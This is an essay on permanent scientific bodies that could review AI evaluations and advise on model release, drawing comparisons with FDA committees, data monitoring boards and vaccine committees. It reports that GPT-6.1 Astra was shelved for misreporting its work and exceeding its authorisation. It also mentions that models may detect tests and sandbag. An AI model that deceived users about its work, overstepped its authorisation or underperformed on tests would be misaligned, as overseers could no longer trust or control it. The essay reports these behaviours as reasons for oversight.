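# Standing scientific bodies that review AI evaluation results and advise on release decisions

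## What a review body does and who decides on releases now

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The same company usually judges the results and decides whether to release the model. A review body would be a permanent group of experts who examine the results by fixed procedures and advise on release, much as committees of outside physicians advise drug regulators.

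Only parts of such a body exist for AI so far. Governments run testing institutes, the European Union has a Scientific Panel whose experts can warn its AI Office about a general-purpose model, and the leading laboratories plan a standards authority of their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to invite outside comment on its risk assessments. It calls this an experiment because it believes there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing them.

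### From a test result to a release decision

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do under pressure. In a simple cyber test, for example, engineers might build a copy of a company's network, put the model on one machine with ordinary hacking tools, and tell it to reach a protected server without human help. They repeat the attempt fifty times and count the successes. The count depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. A model given a poor prompt and a short time limit may fail at a task it would complete with better tools and more computation.

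A count of successes means little without a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards, delay or refusal of release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. One way to reach "Critical" is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, with no human involved.

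Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harm, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, limits on who gets access, and monitoring. OpenAI commits to having them in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice. A published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards in this way is called a safety framework. The release decision is the choice to make a model available to particular people, including the developer's own staff, with particular safeguards.

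A release decision doesn't follow automatically from a score, although the example makes it look that way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A weak result can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a strong result doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI makes the final determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI made such a determination on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, and concludes that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development.

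Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of the argument for a review body starts from the fact that the people who make these judgements work for the company that wants to release the model.

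### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, centres on a document called the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It sets out the evaluations, the safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead.

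The company's specialists assess the risks and write a draft report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders to criticise it too. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about development and release. They share the report and the internal criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and appoint part of its board.

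The one exception is when the decision relies heavily on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little to the danger because competitors' models already create most of it. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Anthropic can release a model publicly between scheduled reports. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving such releases.

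Outside review comes late in the process and is seldom required. Anthropic must obtain it only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

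The reviewer receives a nearly complete report within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have ordinarily decided by then. Anthropic wants to move towards having the outside review finished before the board's, and may later require this. For now, the reviewer can embarrass the company and influence its next decision, but has little chance to affect the current one.

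Older versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made stronger written promises. The May 2025 version required a model either to fall well short of the thresholds or to have the corresponding safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated the plans Anthropic means to carry out regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic now commits to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It can still pause at other times, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

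### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's central review group is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. OpenAI set it up in December 2023 under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its advice can range from approving release to asking for more evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

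That account rests on the framework of April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, gives a newer description of practice. It divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. It is vague about who conducts that review, stating only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company likewise "may" seek the opinion of independent experts or testers. The published documents do not state exactly when these steps are compulsory.

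OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest formal check at either company. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported at the time in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Anthropic's board has no comparable power in the ordinary Risk Report procedure and learns of the decision afterwards.

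Still, the committee is a poor substitute for an outside review body. Its members are directors of OpenAI, whose models they are judging, and they learn about the tests from the managers who want a decision. Nobody applies the same judgement to Anthropic's or Google's models.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI decided against releasing a model. It had unveiled GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, a day before its annual conference for software developers, the company confirmed that it had dropped that release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported the story first.

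Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always report truthfully what it had and had not done, and it went beyond its authorisation. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of the Journal's story, describes the model going ahead with tasks without first asking the user and sometimes trying to use outside tools where that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within bounds can turn lazy and give up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honest reporting.

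Outsiders could tell from this that the decision was real, which two behaviours had caused it, and that the comparison was with GPT-6 Astra. They could also see that OpenAI gave something up, since the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding work unaided and the company had a conference the next day. That is decent evidence that the internal process can stop a product.

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what standard the model had to meet. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse on two safety evaluations and that the Journal's report did not identify them. Neither these accounts nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* give a score, a margin, or the number of runs. They also do not report what the Safety Advisory Group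 recommended or whether the board committee took part.

The published thresholds do little to explain the decision either. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of these categories covers deceiving users about finished work or exceeding one's authorisation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control that mention deception and unauthorised action, but OpenAI labels most of them exploratory. So the company seems to have stopped a model on grounds for which it had published no firm threshold. That may well have been the right decision, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the documents and could not now say whether a slightly better model would pass.

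Wrongly shelving a model mostly costs OpenAI money, while wrongly releasing one can hurt other people. A review body would therefore most want to see the evaluation records of the models that passed, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released within weeks of saying that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

### Four jobs that people confuse

Public debate tends to lump together everyone who checks a developer's work as "independent evaluators". At least four different jobs hide under that label.

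| Role | Question | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | What can this model do? | Developers' own teams, UK AISI, CAISI, METR |
| Auditor | Did the developer follow its own rules, or the law? | Private firms on contract |
| Standard setter | Which tests and thresholds should everyone use? | Standards organisations such as ISO; in part NIST, the US standards agency |
| Reviewer who advises | Does the evidence support this release, and on what conditions? | Company committees; outside reviewers on occasion |

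The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). METR is a private non-profit in California, best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own. All three evaluate models and report their findings, and the developer decides what to do about them.

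About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside audit of whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. It states that the audit covers procedure, not substance, so Anthropic could pass even if it had released a model that it should not have.

These roles overlap in practice. OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, which is closer to setting standards than to testing, and METR and UK AISI have both published analyses of what developers' safety frameworks have in common. CAISI is part of an agency whose risk management framework OpenAI lists among its influences. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, but it becomes a problem when an organisation is asked to judge a test it designed or a threshold it proposed. The founders of a review body would do well to decide beforehand how to handle such cases.

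None of the three testers mainly does the reviewer's job. Anthropic's outside reviewers come closest, since they comment on the company's reasoning and the overall level of risk, but they review only one developer, at its invitation.

### The case for a permanent body

The best argument for a review body is that it is independent of the company selling the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most of the companies hedged their important promises with phrases like "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

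The study rates policy documents rather than companies' conduct, and it predates the 2026 versions of those policies. It acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores.

Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. One reason it gives is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

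Anthropic and OpenAI already use different criteria for AI that speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's tests is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. A comparable OpenAI test, for its Critical threshold, is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold speed-up from automation would meet Anthropic's test but, on that measure, fall well short of OpenAI's. A permanent body could apply one criterion to both companies, or at least point out the difference.

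A review body's own records matter because companies reorganise and rewrite their policies. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It keeps a detailed log of the changes, but Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks whose commitments had weakened without clear justification. Without such a log, outsiders can hardly tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) described a one-year term for the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The following summer the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A body with its own archive could compare a new model with one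 it had reviewed two years earlier, even if the staff involved had left the company.

Committees are slow, but a permanent body could still be faster than a panel assembled for each model, whose members must be recruited, checked for conflicts of interest and bound to secrecy before they can start reviewing. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and a new panel could spend that month on paperwork.

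### The case against

Delay remains a serious objection. If a review takes the 30 days that Anthropic allows its outside reviewers, and a developer releases a new model every month, each review ends as the next model arrives. In defence of its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic raises a more serious concern that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. If a body reviewed only willing companies, the burden of waiting would fall on the most cautious of them. This is a good argument against a body with partial coverage, but a much weaker one against a body that covers every leading developer or reviews in stages while the model is still in training.

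Capture is the risk that reviewers come to share the views of the companies they review. Few people understand dangerous-capability testing, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on one for access to its models. Anthropic's conditions for its outside reviewers address part of this risk. A reviewer may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for revenue and reputation. These conditions deal with money and close relationships, but they do little to stop a reviewer from softening a judgement to keep access to the next model. A permanent body is more exposed to that pressure than a panel that meets once, because it deals with the same few companies year after year.

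False assurance may be the hardest of the three to fix, because even a competent and honest body can cause it. Reviewers depend on tests that others ran. In 2024 Anthropic looked back at its own evaluations and found that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It disclosed the gap and judged the risk that it had badly underestimated the models to be low, but a reviewer who received only the scores would not have known that these techniques were missing. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge in their policies. Where OpenAI cannot overcome deliberate underperformance, it assumes a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

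Customers and legislators who will never read the evaluation record would take an expert committee's "no objection" seriously. If the tests behind it were weak, it would leave the public worse informed than the company's word alone, because most people already discount what a seller says about its own product.

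## Medical advisory committees and disease surveillance as models

For decades, medicine has used committees of outside experts to review companies' data before a public decision. Some committees see secret results while a trial is still running, and others meet in public. Their advice may have no legal force, or it may impose a duty on a minister. The table compares six of these committees.

| Body | Who supplies the data | Who sees it | What it advises | Whom the advice binds | How failure shows |
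|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee (US) | The company seeking approval; agency staff add their own analysis | Members and, for the most part, the public | Whether to approve a drug | Nobody; the agency decides | Harm or missing benefit after approval |
| Data monitoring board | The trial's doctors, through an independent statistician | The board alone, until the trial ends | Continue, change or stop the trial | Usually nobody; the sponsor decides | Avoidable deaths, or a benefit that later trials can't find |
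| Vaccine committee (US) | Manufacturers and public health agencies | Members and the public | Who should get which vaccine | Insurers, once the government adopts the advice | Outbreaks, side effects, doctors who look elsewhere for advice |
| Vaccine committee (Britain) | Manufacturers, health agencies, academic modellers | Members; the public gets minutes | Whether a vaccination programme is worth its cost | In England, the health secretary, on certain questions | Outbreaks, side effects |
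| WHO influenza strain meeting | National laboratories | Participants; the public gets a summary | Which strains next season's vaccine should contain | Nobody; regulators and manufacturers normally follow | A poorly matched vaccine within the year |
| WHO emergency committee | Governments and WHO staff | Members; the public gets a statement | Whether an outbreak is an international emergency | Nobody; the Director-General decides | A late alarm or a needless one |

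### How the FDA uses its committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. A company seeking approval submits its trial results, and the agency's staff reanalyse them. In difficult or controversial cases, the FDA can also convene an advisory committee of outside physicians, statisticians and other specialists, with some seats for patients and consumers. The company and the agency each present their analysis, members of the public can usually comment, and the committee usually votes. The FDA chooses which drugs to refer to a committee and writes the question it votes on.

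FDA advisory committees combine permanent members, who generally serve for several years, with temporary voting members who know the disease under review (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). An AI review body could do the same, since no small group will know virology, network security and machine learning equally well, but it would need to be able to recruit at short notice. In May 2025, a hiring freeze kept the FDA from adding specialists to a meeting on four cancer drug applications. An agency insider called the result "absolute chaos" in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* ("adcomm" is the industry's word for these committees).

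The FDA doesn't have to follow its committees' advice, but it usually does. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the drug committees between 2010 and 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that they could compare with a later decision. In most of the disagreements over new drugs, the agency approved a drug that a committee had opposed. By late 2022 it had approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee had supported and a third of those that a committee had opposed.

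That third is less damning than it seems, because one year after the vote the FDA was still withholding approval from 88% of the drugs with a negative vote. Those it eventually approved took a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote, which is long enough for new evidence to arrive. It is more troubling that the agency seldom took that evidence back to its advisers. It held second votes on only eight new drugs in twelve years, and in six of those votes the committee switched from no to yes.

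The 88% agreement rate also does not show how much the committees influence the agency. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the agency, or may merely predict what it would have done anyway. The agency may also arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants. Similarly, if developers followed an AI review body's advice nine times out of ten, it might be because they respected the advice or because the body had learned to ask little of them.

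The best-known disagreement is over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 despite its advisers' near-unanimous vote against it. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of the 409 meetings. The agency explained its decision in that case, but researchers cited by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, found that it typically doesn't. Committee members interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* made the same complaint and said that nobody had trained them for the role.

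### Fewer meetings and hand-picked panels

The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Between 2010 and 2021, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 55% to 6%, according to research cited in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. So the decline began long before the second Trump administration, but it became much steeper then, after a partial recovery. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports 14 meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before. Abrams, who counts meeting days, gets 15 and 41. BioSpace cites a count of seven from the investment bank Jefferies, against an average of 12 in the preceding four years. The three sources evidently count different things, but each shows a large drop.

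Jefferies also found that the FDA went against its advisers on three of the seven occasions in 2025, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to prove that the rate had changed, because at the old rate three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

A senior FDA official told reporters in March 2026 that the committees are slow and costly and that their members "do not do their homework". According to FAS, all the committees on medical products cost about $10.6 million to run in the 2024 fiscal year, a small amount for an agency that spends billions. The cost to companies is a better argument against the committees. Sydnexis, which is developing a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting that the FDA then called off. The agency rejected the drug two months later.

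The official also mentioned conflicts of interest, and the critics have some evidence for this concern. *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, summarises several studies. In a review of 385 meetings, 27% included at least one voting member with a disclosed appearance of a conflict. Another study, of 1,379 members, found that those with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote for approval. That doesn't prove that money changed their votes, since companies may hire experts who already believe in the drug.

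The FDA checks for conflicts of interest by reviewing committee members' financial disclosure forms. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from GAO, Congress's audit office, calls for more openness about how the FDA judges what it finds. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point to a gap in the rules. The FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer members, some of whom belong to groups that drug companies fund.

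In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. The agency was already publishing its rejection letters. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objects that these letters explain a decision after it is made, whereas the agency can use a committee meeting to get advice beforehand. A safety report that an AI developer publishes on the day of release also explains a decision that has already been made.

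The FDA had also convened six "expert panels" by February 2026, on subjects such as food allergies and testosterone. These panels operated outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to meet in public and address members' conflicts of interest. According to Abrams, the public could not testify at the menopause panel, and the FDA released no background materials and recorded no statements about conflicts of interest. The FDA later removed most of the boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, from oestrogen products. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the change was "based on" the panel, and Daval and Kesselheim have questioned whether such panels are lawful, RAPS reported.

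Removing the warnings may have been justified. But an official who picks experts after choosing the question can nearly always find some who agree with him, so their agreement is poor evidence that he is right. Members of a standing committee are at least chosen before anyone knows which cases they will review.

Regular FDA advisory committee meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, which BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* linked to wider strain at the agency. In September a device panel voted in favour of a test meant to detect many cancers early, BioWorld reported. The committees had continued to exist during the gap but had no power to convene themselves. The researchers cited by RAPS want the FDA to publish criteria for deciding which drugs go to a committee. An AI review body that needed an invitation from the developer would also be unable to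 start its own reviews.

### The board that watches a trial

An FDA committee usually sees results once a trial has finished, while a data monitoring board sees them as the trial runs. Most large trials of treatments for deadly diseases have such a board, a small group of physicians and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug or a placebo. Somebody has to know in case the drug is killing people, so an independent statistician compares the two groups' results for the board.

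The board then advises the sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor normally receives the recommendation without the interim results behind it. A company that knew the interim results might adjust the trial to suit them, and doctors who heard rumours of a benefit might refuse to let their patients risk being given a placebo.

The board's charter states when it will look at the results and what would justify stopping the trial. These rules need to be strict because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If the drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly find a difference in 5% of trials. Five evenly spaced tests, each at 5%, will wrongly find one in about 14%.

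In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is almost impossible to cross at first and becomes easier to cross as data accumulate. For a trial of 2,000 patients with five looks at the data, it keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%. In the table, z is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug has no effect.

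| Patients so far | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 800 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 1,200 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 1,600 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

If 60 of the 400 patients on placebo and 40 of the 400 on the drug have died by the second look, the death rates are 15% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, and z is 2.14. This difference would be significant in an ordinary test, but z is below the boundary of 3.23, so the trial continues. If 90 of 600 patients on placebo and 54 of 600 on the drug have died by the third look, z is 3.20. This is above the boundary of 2.63, and the board would normally recommend stopping so that everyone can have the drug. It can still advise otherwise because of side effects, doubtful data or conflicting results from other trials.

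For AI, the best model of a review that takes place before the decision is a clinical trial's data monitoring board. The board sees confidential data early, and the sponsor has already agreed to rules for stopping the trial. OpenAI had published no such rule for the behaviour that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The statistical rules that trial boards use are harder to apply to AI evaluations. A stopping boundary works because patients are assigned to the drug at random and doctors can count deaths reliably. Reviewers can also calculate a margin of error for a model's fifty attempts to break into a test network, but the greater doubt is usually whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, and no boundary corrects for that. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary also guards against claiming a benefit that doesn't exist, while an AI reviewer mostly worries about missing a real danger. Trial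 boards often accept weaker evidence when they stop a trial for harm, and an AI body would have reason to do the same.

### Vaccine committees and the officials above them

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get a vaccine after a regulator has licensed it. The committee reviews manufacturers' trials alongside public data on disease and side effects, and votes in public. The CDC's director can reject the advice, but if the director adopts it, most private insurers have to cover the vaccine. The committee's votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families may be unable to afford them.

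In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, arguing that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. Abrams writes that most of the replacements were anti-vaccination ideologues, scientifically unqualified, or both, and calls their three meetings that year chaotic. Public Citizen is a fierce critic of the administration, so its verdict on the new members should be read with some caution. But the committee's advice clearly changed in December, when it voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccination at birth for most newborns. By then the American Academy of Pediatrics and several states were issuing their own vaccine recommendations.

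The committee kept its name, its charter and its place in insurance law, but Kennedy could change its advice because he had the power to appoint its members and, in practice, to remove them. Their fixed terms did not protect them. The legal consequences that gave the committee its influence also made it worth taking over, so giving an AI review body's advice more force could create the same problem.

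Other health committees fared worse. According to Abrams, the health department terminated 75 of 273 committees in 2025. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) puts the number at 79 by July. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members of that agency's committees, a job career staff used to handle.

Britain's health secretary has a little less freedom to reject expert advice. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation uses manufacturers' data, some of it confidential, as well as official surveillance and models of cost and benefit. Regulations from 2009 require the health secretary to carry out its recommendations on national vaccination programmes in England, as far as is reasonably practicable, if the health secretary asked for the recommendation and the committee has shown that the programme is cost-effective.

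The duty is also one-sided, because ministers can offer a vaccine that the committee has not recommended. In September 2021 the committee declined to recommend Covid vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it judged the health benefit too small. It suggested that ministers consult the chief medical officers, who also considered the disruption to schooling and supported vaccination. The government then went ahead. Because the committee had published its reasoning, the public could see that the two groups of advisers had considered different questions.

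### Influenza strains and health emergencies

The influenza virus changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) gathers experts twice a year to recommend which strains to include, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. National laboratories collect samples from patients and send some of the viruses to a few specialised centres, which study the viruses' genes and test how well antibodies against older strains recognise them. Production takes about half a year, so the experts have to forecast which strains will be common months later.

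The World Health Organization's recommendations on which viruses flu vaccines should target are not binding, but regulators and manufacturers nearly always follow them because everyone benefits from preparing for the same viruses. The FDA normally also consults its own vaccine committee on the choice, but it cancelled that meeting in 2025.

The experts at the flu strain meeting learn of their mistakes faster than most expert bodies do. In the 2014–15 season, one of the main viruses drifted away from the chosen strain, and American researchers estimated that the vaccine prevented only about 19% of the illness it was meant to prevent. A body that advises on rare, catastrophic AI risks would seldom get such feedback, but it could practise by making smaller predictions, such as whether outsiders will defeat a particular safeguard within six months.

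Emergencies follow a different procedure. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General convenes a committee of experts when an outbreak may threaten other countries. The committee meets in private and advises whether to declare an international emergency. In July 2022, nine members opposed a declaration over mpox and six supported one. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency anyway and publicly explained why.

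A WHO emergency committee depends on governments for much of its information, but governments have a reason to keep quiet about outbreaks, because the news can reduce trade and tourism. The International Health Regulations therefore let the WHO use other sources, such as news reports, and ask the government concerned to confirm or deny them. AI developers have a similar incentive to keep quiet. Even with good information, the WHO can be slow to act. It knew of the West African Ebola epidemic in March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until August.

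### The trouble with an "FDA for AI"

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want a public authority to approve powerful models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a similar system to the US Senate in 2023, with a licensing agency, tests that models must pass and independent audits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, later asked former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists how useful the comparison was. These experts did not always agree, according to *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, the institute's memo listing ten conclusions. The full report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor.

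One objection is that the FDA approves a drug for a stated purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The institute thinks FDA-style approval would suit finished applications, such as a program that screens job applicants. For the underlying model, nobody can list in advance all the harms to test for, so the institute suggests that the regulation of systemic risk in finance may be a better guide.

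This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe in general. It is weaker against a body that checks whether a model crosses a few named thresholds, such as OpenAI's for automated cyberattacks, because those thresholds already specify the harm. Such a body would still miss harms that nobody had specified.

The lack of an agreed measure of benefit is harder to overcome. Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA agree on an "end point", the result that will count as success. It might be survival, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as a shrinking tumour. A committee can then weigh the drug's side effects against its benefit, often for the same patients. Developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims about benefits that are specific enough to test. Even if they did, it isn't obvious how to weigh the hours saved by a million programmers against a slightly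 higher chance of a biological attack on people who never used the model.

AI Now would require developers to produce evidence of benefits to society. Until someone works out how to measure those benefits, an AI review body can say that a model crosses a threshold or that its safeguards look too weak, but it lacks the basis an FDA committee has for saying that the risk is worth taking.

Review speed is another difficulty. A drug stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing AI systems and the data flowing through them. GPT-6 Astra and the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra would both have fit within the FDA's median of 74 days between a positive vote and approval, with a month left over. Influenza vaccine regulation suggests a solution. Regulators examine the product and the manufacturing process thoroughly once, then check the changes when the strains are updated, without requiring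 a full new trial. An AI body could likewise study a developer's testing methods and safeguards in depth and give each new version a shorter review. A new strain seldom makes the vaccine itself more dangerous, but a new model may well have abilities its predecessor lacked, so the body would need a rule for when to repeat the full review.

Finally, the developer holds the data. The FDA can demand trial results because a company cannot sell its drug without approval. AI Now considers this control over market entry the main source of the agency's power, and found no equivalent for AI. In red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, the company generally chooses the methods and the measures of success. Without the FDA's power, even an equally expert committee could see only what the developer chose to show it.

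The report also describes a benefit of that power largely separate from refusing bad drugs. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how medicines worked until the FDA made companies find out. A review body might produce similar knowledge about AI if it kept asking for the same missing experiment. The FDA's funding is a less attractive precedent. Company fees pay for 65% of its work, by one 2022 estimate, and the agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use them.

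### Counting AI incidents after release

The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug, because trials miss some of them. AI has no comparable official system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, but that count is not a measure of risk. A review body could still learn from such a record and might reopen its advice on a model if serious harm appeared.

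The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and what share of the harms anybody reports. If people use an AI agent 10 million times in its first year, and one use in a million causes harm, there are ten incidents. If half of them reach the database, that makes five reports. The next year, the developer halves the rate of harm, but people use the agent 40 million times, so there are 20 incidents and, at the same reporting rate, ten reports. Reports have doubled even though each use is half as likely to cause harm. Total harm has also doubled, which matters for public policy, but a regulator who saw only the reports could not tell whether use, the rate of harm, or the rate of reporting had changed.

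Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a solution from epidemiology. During the Covid pandemic, governments could not measure infections precisely, so they sorted the situation into broad phases and matched their measures to the phase. The paper proposes six for each type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence. Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody was looking.
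2. Rare occurrence. Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated. Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated. The rate settles at a persistently high level.
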